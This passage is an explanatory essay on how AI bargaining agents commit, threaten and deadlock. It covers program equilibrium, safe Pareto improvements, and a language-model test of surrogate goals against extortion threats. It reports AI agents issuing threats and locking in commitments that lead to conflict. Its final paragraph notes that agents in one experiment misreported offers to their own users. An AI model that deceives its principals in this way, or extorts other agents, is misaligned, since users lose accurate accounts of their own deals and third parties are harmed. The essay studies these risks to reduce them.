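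Once the shop has refused, its rival gains nothing by buying the ads, so the threat is not subgame perfect. To be believed, the rival needs either a commitment, such as an agent programmed to buy the ads after any refusal, or a reputation for following through.

If the rival threatens many shops and 40% give in, it gains an average of 0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 100 = 60 dollars per threat. It still carries out 60% of its threats, and each one it carries out costs the two sides a combined 600 dollars. The threats are profitable as long as more than a quarter of shops give in. If the rival stopped carrying out its threats, shops would learn to refuse.

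The language models that bargained over road space rarely made threats, but they had no way to harm each other, so this is little evidence of how agents that can harm each other would behave.

### The race to commit first

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible commitment it has learned about, and it threatens anyone it expects to give in. Each side therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, which may mean committing before it has thought carefully. Who moves first depends less on timing than on knowledge, so an agent that works out the other side's commitment before making its own has in effect moved second.

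A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes how binding commitments could go wrong. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something, but each needs time to verify what the other has locked in, so both may commit before either sees that the other has done the same. In a worse example from Kokotajlo, two AIs bind themselves to punish bullies, but one counts asking for more than Nash's bargaining solution gives as bullying, while the other uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

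One objection is that a capable agent would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to be early pushes agents to commit while they are less wise than they will later become. Another objection is that people seldom make brutal threats. He answers that software can bind itself by changing its code, that some AIs may be hard to retaliate against, and that concern for reputation may restrain them less. He also says he is not certain the problem is big.

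Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes agents that reconsider an early commitment when they become aware of a possibility they had not considered. This would help an agent that had committed to Nash's rule without having heard of any other. However, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) points out that it would not help two agents that knew all the rules and each chose to ignore the other's demand.

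The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

The race argument applies best to agents with large stakes, few future dealings and full control over their own commitments. A bicycle seller's agent meets none of these conditions. The seller could still cause deadlock by locking in a floor of 88 dollars without knowing that the buyer has locked in a ceiling of 52.

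### Programs that read each other

One remedy is to let each side's commitment depend on the other's. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) explains the basic trick, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

For the bicycle, such a program could be: "If the other program is a copy of this one, trade at 70 dollars. Otherwise, insist on gaining 48." If both sides submit it, each gains 30 dollars. A buyer who submits anything else faces a seller who insists on a price of 88, so he gains at most 12. Neither side can do better by switching programs, whereas either could if both simply stayed flexible.

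The trick works equally well with any other price between 52 and 88 dollars, such as 80. But if the seller submits the 80-dollar version and the buyer submits the 70-dollar version, neither program finds a copy of itself, both insist on 48, and the sale fails. These programs make an agreed price stable but don't help the two sides agree on one.

Programs that compare each other's text are also brittle, since one extra space makes two programs count as different. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that run each other instead, so that programs that act the same are treated the same.

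A language-model agent is much harder to read than a few lines of code. The other side would need its model, its prompt and the software around it, and a prompt that anyone can read reveals the reservation price. It is more practical to put the commitment in a short piece of code that both sides can inspect, and to keep the rest private.

Conditional commitments are already common. An ordinary contract, for example, binds each party only if the other is bound. But such commitments don't always serve the public. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that when competing sellers all promise to match each other's prices, charging the monopoly price can become each seller's best choice.

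### Before and after the programs are known

In program games, both sides usually submit their programs at the same time. A more realistic model divides bargaining into two stages, before and after each side knows which single program the other has committed to. In the second stage, the programs state their demands and what they will do if there is no deal. If the demands are compatible, the sale goes through. Otherwise, the programs may walk away or carry out a threat.

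Most of the strategy comes before that point. An agent can make a partial commitment, which rules out some programs without settling on one. For example, the seller might publish a rule that her agent will treat both sides symmetrically, and work out the details later. An agent can also open or close the channel through which it learns about the other side's commitments.

Closing a channel can make sense for a seller who is still preparing a program that the buyer will be able to verify. In the meantime, he might bind himself to a price of 52, but only if he expects this to influence her. He has less reason to do so if he knows that she won't read his messages until her program is ready. The danger is that he will close his channel too.

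A buyer who looks at the seller's program before choosing his own could end up worse off. He is probably planning to adapt to what he sees, so the seller's program could demand more from any buyer who looked first. He would then have to choose between a poor deal and the risk of no deal. A promise to back down if the demands clash has the same weakness. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an AI that drops its commitment when faced with incompatible demands gives the other side a reason to make them.

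These incentives are a reason not to assume that agents will reach a Nash equilibrium. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) requires only that each program is best given its principal's beliefs about the other program, even if those beliefs are wrong.

In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Each principal values their own favorite time slot at 3, the other's favorite at 1, a third slot at 1, and no meeting at 0. If each principal thinks the other's assistant will probably yield to a firm demand, each tells their own assistant to insist. Both choices are reasonable given those beliefs, but the meeting never happens.

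Better reasoning may not correct such beliefs. The range of possible programs is huge, and an agent's behavior in small disputes may be a poor guide to its behavior in a large one. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* adds that agents with different histories will have learned to bargain against different opponents, so they may not reason alike even if all are highly capable. The case for equilibrium is stronger in a marketplace with thousands of similar sales, where each side can learn how often the other holds firm.

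### Refusing unfair demands at random

A buyer who refuses every unequal split gives the seller a good reason to offer an equal one, but he loses the whole deal whenever she asks for more. By refusing only some of the time, he can still discourage large demands while losing fewer deals.

If the seller demands $42 of the $60 surplus, a price of $82, the buyer's agent accepts with a probability just under 30/42, or about 71%. The seller's expected gain is then just under 42 × 30/42 = $30, slightly less than she would get by asking for an even split. The buyer expects to gain about $12.90, whereas he would get nothing if his agent always refused. At a price of $99, the agent would accept with a probability just under 30/59, so even this extreme demand would succeed about half the time, but the seller would still expect slightly less than from an even split.

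The policy also limits the loss when two honest agents disagree about what is fair. If the seller's agent asks for 80 dollars because it follows Nash's rule, and the buyer's agent considers 70 dollars fair, the buyer's agent accepts just under 75% of the time, and the two sides lose an average of 15 dollars. If the buyer's agent considers 77 dollars fair, it accepts about 92.5% of the time, and the average loss is 4.50 dollars, compared with 60 dollars if it always refused.

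Threats are harder to discourage this way. The rival bicycle shop profits if more than 25% of its threats succeed, so the threatened shop's agent has to refuse slightly more than 75% of the time. If the rival threatens anyway, it will usually end up buying the ads.

The seller has to be able to verify that the buyer's agent follows the policy and that a refusal is final. If the agent refuses at random but then resumes haggling, the seller loses little. The buyer also has to know how large the surplus is. A seller who falsely claims that 60 dollars is her lowest price could ask for 80 as an even split, and the buyer's agent would accept every time.

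The policy also works only on a seller who adapts to it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that she may have committed to her own policy without looking at his, for the same reason that he chose his without looking at hers. When both do this, some sales will fail. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* finds no convincing argument that most superintelligent AIs would come to share the same idea of fairness.

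### Making failure cheaper without changing the demands

Since agents may never agree on a fair price, some researchers look for ways to make failed negotiations less harmful without changing anyone's demands. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the term safe Pareto improvement in 2022. It means a change in how the sides bargain that leaves nobody worse off and can leave someone better off, whatever strategies they started with. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

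In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) have the two sides first play a token game, with words as the only moves, and commit to real actions that depend on the result. If the token game's payoffs are a rescaled version of the original game's, the two sides have no strategic reason to play it differently. One example halves every payoff and adds 2.5, so a crash gives each player −2 instead of −9, and the best result for each is still worth 5.

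Their most surprising scheme uses an outside investor, and it fits the game in which the bicycle's seller and buyer each commit to gaining 48 dollars or stay flexible. In the mixed equilibrium of that game, they deadlock 36% of the time and each expects to gain $19.20. The scheme would work like this:

- The two sides play the game with tokens and promise that the bicycle will change hands whatever the result. If the tokens show a deadlock, the buyer pays 100 dollars, the seller receives 40, and the investor gets the other 60. Neither side gains anything, just as in a real deadlock.
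- Before they play, the investor pays for this right. It is worth 36% of 60 dollars, or $21.60, and the two sides split the payment evenly.
- Each side now expects to gain 19.20 + 10.80 = 30 dollars, as much as if both had been flexible.

Both sides must be able to verify that the other will honor the token result and that the investor isn't secretly working with anyone, because a seller who owned the investor's share would want a deadlock. The price the investor pays also has to stay hidden in escrow until the game is over, since both sides would infer from a high price that the investor expects them to clash. Both sides also have to know the surplus, which bicycle traders normally don't.

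Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested other schemes on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 to 9 actions per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make agreeing on which improvement to use harder, because payments can shift the benefit from one player to the other.

### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, apply the same idea to threats. The principal gives an agent an extra goal that the principal doesn't care about, so that other agents can threaten that goal instead of something the principal values.

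The threatened bicycle shop could make its agent care as much about the rival burning 100 dollars as about the rival spending 100 dollars on ads. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead. The agent gives in as often as before, so the rival still expects to gain 60 dollars per threat. But when the agent refuses, the rival burns its own money and the shop loses nothing. If the agent gives in 40% of the time, the shop's expected loss per threat falls from 420 dollars to 120.

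The rival must be able to verify that the agent responds to both threats in the same way. If the agent ignored the threat to burn money, the rival would go back to threatening it with the ads. Even if the agent responds to both equally, the rival has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the real threat, though this could backfire if the threatener hasn't noticed the surrogate goal.

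A simpler policy would be never to give in to threats. That could work if every threatener knew about the policy and believed it, but one who had already committed to a threat would carry out the real harm. Surrogate goals take nothing from the other side, so it has no reason to resist them. But they leave the shop exposed to extortion, because the agent still gives in as often as before.

### A test on language models

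Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can hold such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumors about him. In a second version of each scenario, the threatener instead threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. In a third, it makes a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

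The researchers first had to adjust the models' ordinary behavior. Some models seemed never to give in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The final prompts produced more varied responses. The researchers then compared four ways to add the surrogate goal:

- A prompt explained the idea and told the model to adopt the goal.
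- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer the surrogate threat as it would answer the real one.
- A three-step procedure had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding real threat, and answer the translation. Each step ran in a separate conversation.
- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

Because the conversations are separate, the model that decides whether to give in is never told that the threat was harmless. It might refuse more often if it were told.

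Fine-tuning brought the model's responses to the surrogate threat closest to its original responses to the real one. The three-step procedure did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to real threats essentially unchanged. With GPT-3.5, however, the three-step procedure gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model refused so many translations.

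The goal could also affect how models behave in other situations. In 1,216 scenarios without threats, the models could act to keep money from burning, for example in an art installation. The three-step procedure changed the probability that they would by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when models reasoned first and by more than 10 when they didn't, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard ability tests, mostly because the model refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step procedure overall.

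These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably follow the simple prompt better. A larger limitation is that the experiment tested only the target of the threat. No threatener chose between the two threats or checked whether the agent's goal was genuine, so nobody knows how often real threateners would switch to the harmless threat.

### Why each side might agree to take part

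A change that ends up benefiting everyone may still look risky beforehand. A seller might worry that buyers will push harder if they know her agent will accept a fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which using such an agent would not leave her worse off.

DiGiovanni and colleagues studied renegotiation programs, which add one rule to an ordinary bargaining program. If both sides' programs have the rule and their ordinary programs would clash, each proposes an improvement, and they take it if the proposals match. In every other case, each does what its ordinary program would have done. Adding the rule can therefore only help a seller, provided the buyer's program doesn't treat her worse for having it. The researchers assume that each side is certain of this.

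The two sides still have to propose the same improvement. In a more advanced version, each program lists several outcomes it would accept, and the list can depend on the other program. Suppose a marketplace allows only prices from 52 to 88 dollars, so that any sale gains each side at least 12 dollars. The seller's program can safely list every outcome in which the buyer gains exactly 12 dollars and she gains between 12 and 48. None of these is better for him than giving in completely, so the list gives him no new reason to hold out. If his program makes the same list with the roles reversed, the two lists share one outcome, in which each side gains 12 dollars. They could reach it through a lottery with a 40% chance of a sale at 70 dollars.

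DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each side is willing to use a program that guarantees it at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. They also show that self-interest doesn't always give the two sides a reason to use programs that guarantee more than that.

Without the price limits, the guarantee gives no protection against deadlock over the bicycle, because the worst efficient deal leaves one side with no gain. It protects much better against escalation, because the threatened shop would lose at most 300 dollars, the same as if it gave in, instead of 500.

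The scheme also requires programs that can read each other exactly and principals who know each other's payoffs. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a principal may start with a higher demand if failure becomes less harmful, much as a driver may take more risks after buying insurance. The other side may therefore take part only if it can verify that the demand would have been the same without the scheme, which is hard to prove.

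Developers could also rule out such schemes by accident. In the Center's example, a company strictly forbids its AI to change its goals without human approval. If a conflict then breaks out and the AI can't reach a human, it can't adopt a surrogate goal.

### A mediator, a default price or a person to call

Ordinary marketplaces have simpler tools, which don't require agents to read each other's code.

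A mediator could help a seller whose agent can't go below 90 dollars and a buyer whose agent can't go above 55. Each principal privately tells the mediator their true limit, and if the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's, the mediator names the price halfway between them. Both sides must be able to verify that the mediator treats them alike and doesn't pass on what they reveal. They can't verify that the other side reported its limit honestly, so some worthwhile sales will still fail, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's result implies. A mediator also can't help if the principals can't release their agents from the limits they were locked into.

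A deadline with a default price gives the two sides a fallback if they can't agree. The marketplace could announce that if they haven't agreed by six o'clock, the bicycle sells for 70 dollars unless either refuses. The default tends to become the price of every deal, because a seller who can get 70 by waiting won't take 65. It then works much like a price posted by the marketplace, and it fails when one side's limit rules out 70. Both sides have to be able to verify the clock and the default price. They also have to be able to verify that neither agent can extend the deadline or block the default with a limit its principal no longer wants.

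A person can also step in at deadlock, as Pactum's clients do when an offer falls outside the agent's range. If only the seller is called in, buyers learn to cause deadlocks to reach someone who can give a discount. The marketplace could avoid this by contacting both principals at once and privately asking each whether 70 dollars is acceptable. It would announce a deal only if both said yes, so a buyer who refused would not learn whether the seller had agreed. Both principals need to be able to verify that they were asked the same question and that their answers stay secret. Each should also see the other side's actual last offer, since agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment sometimes misreported offers to their own users.
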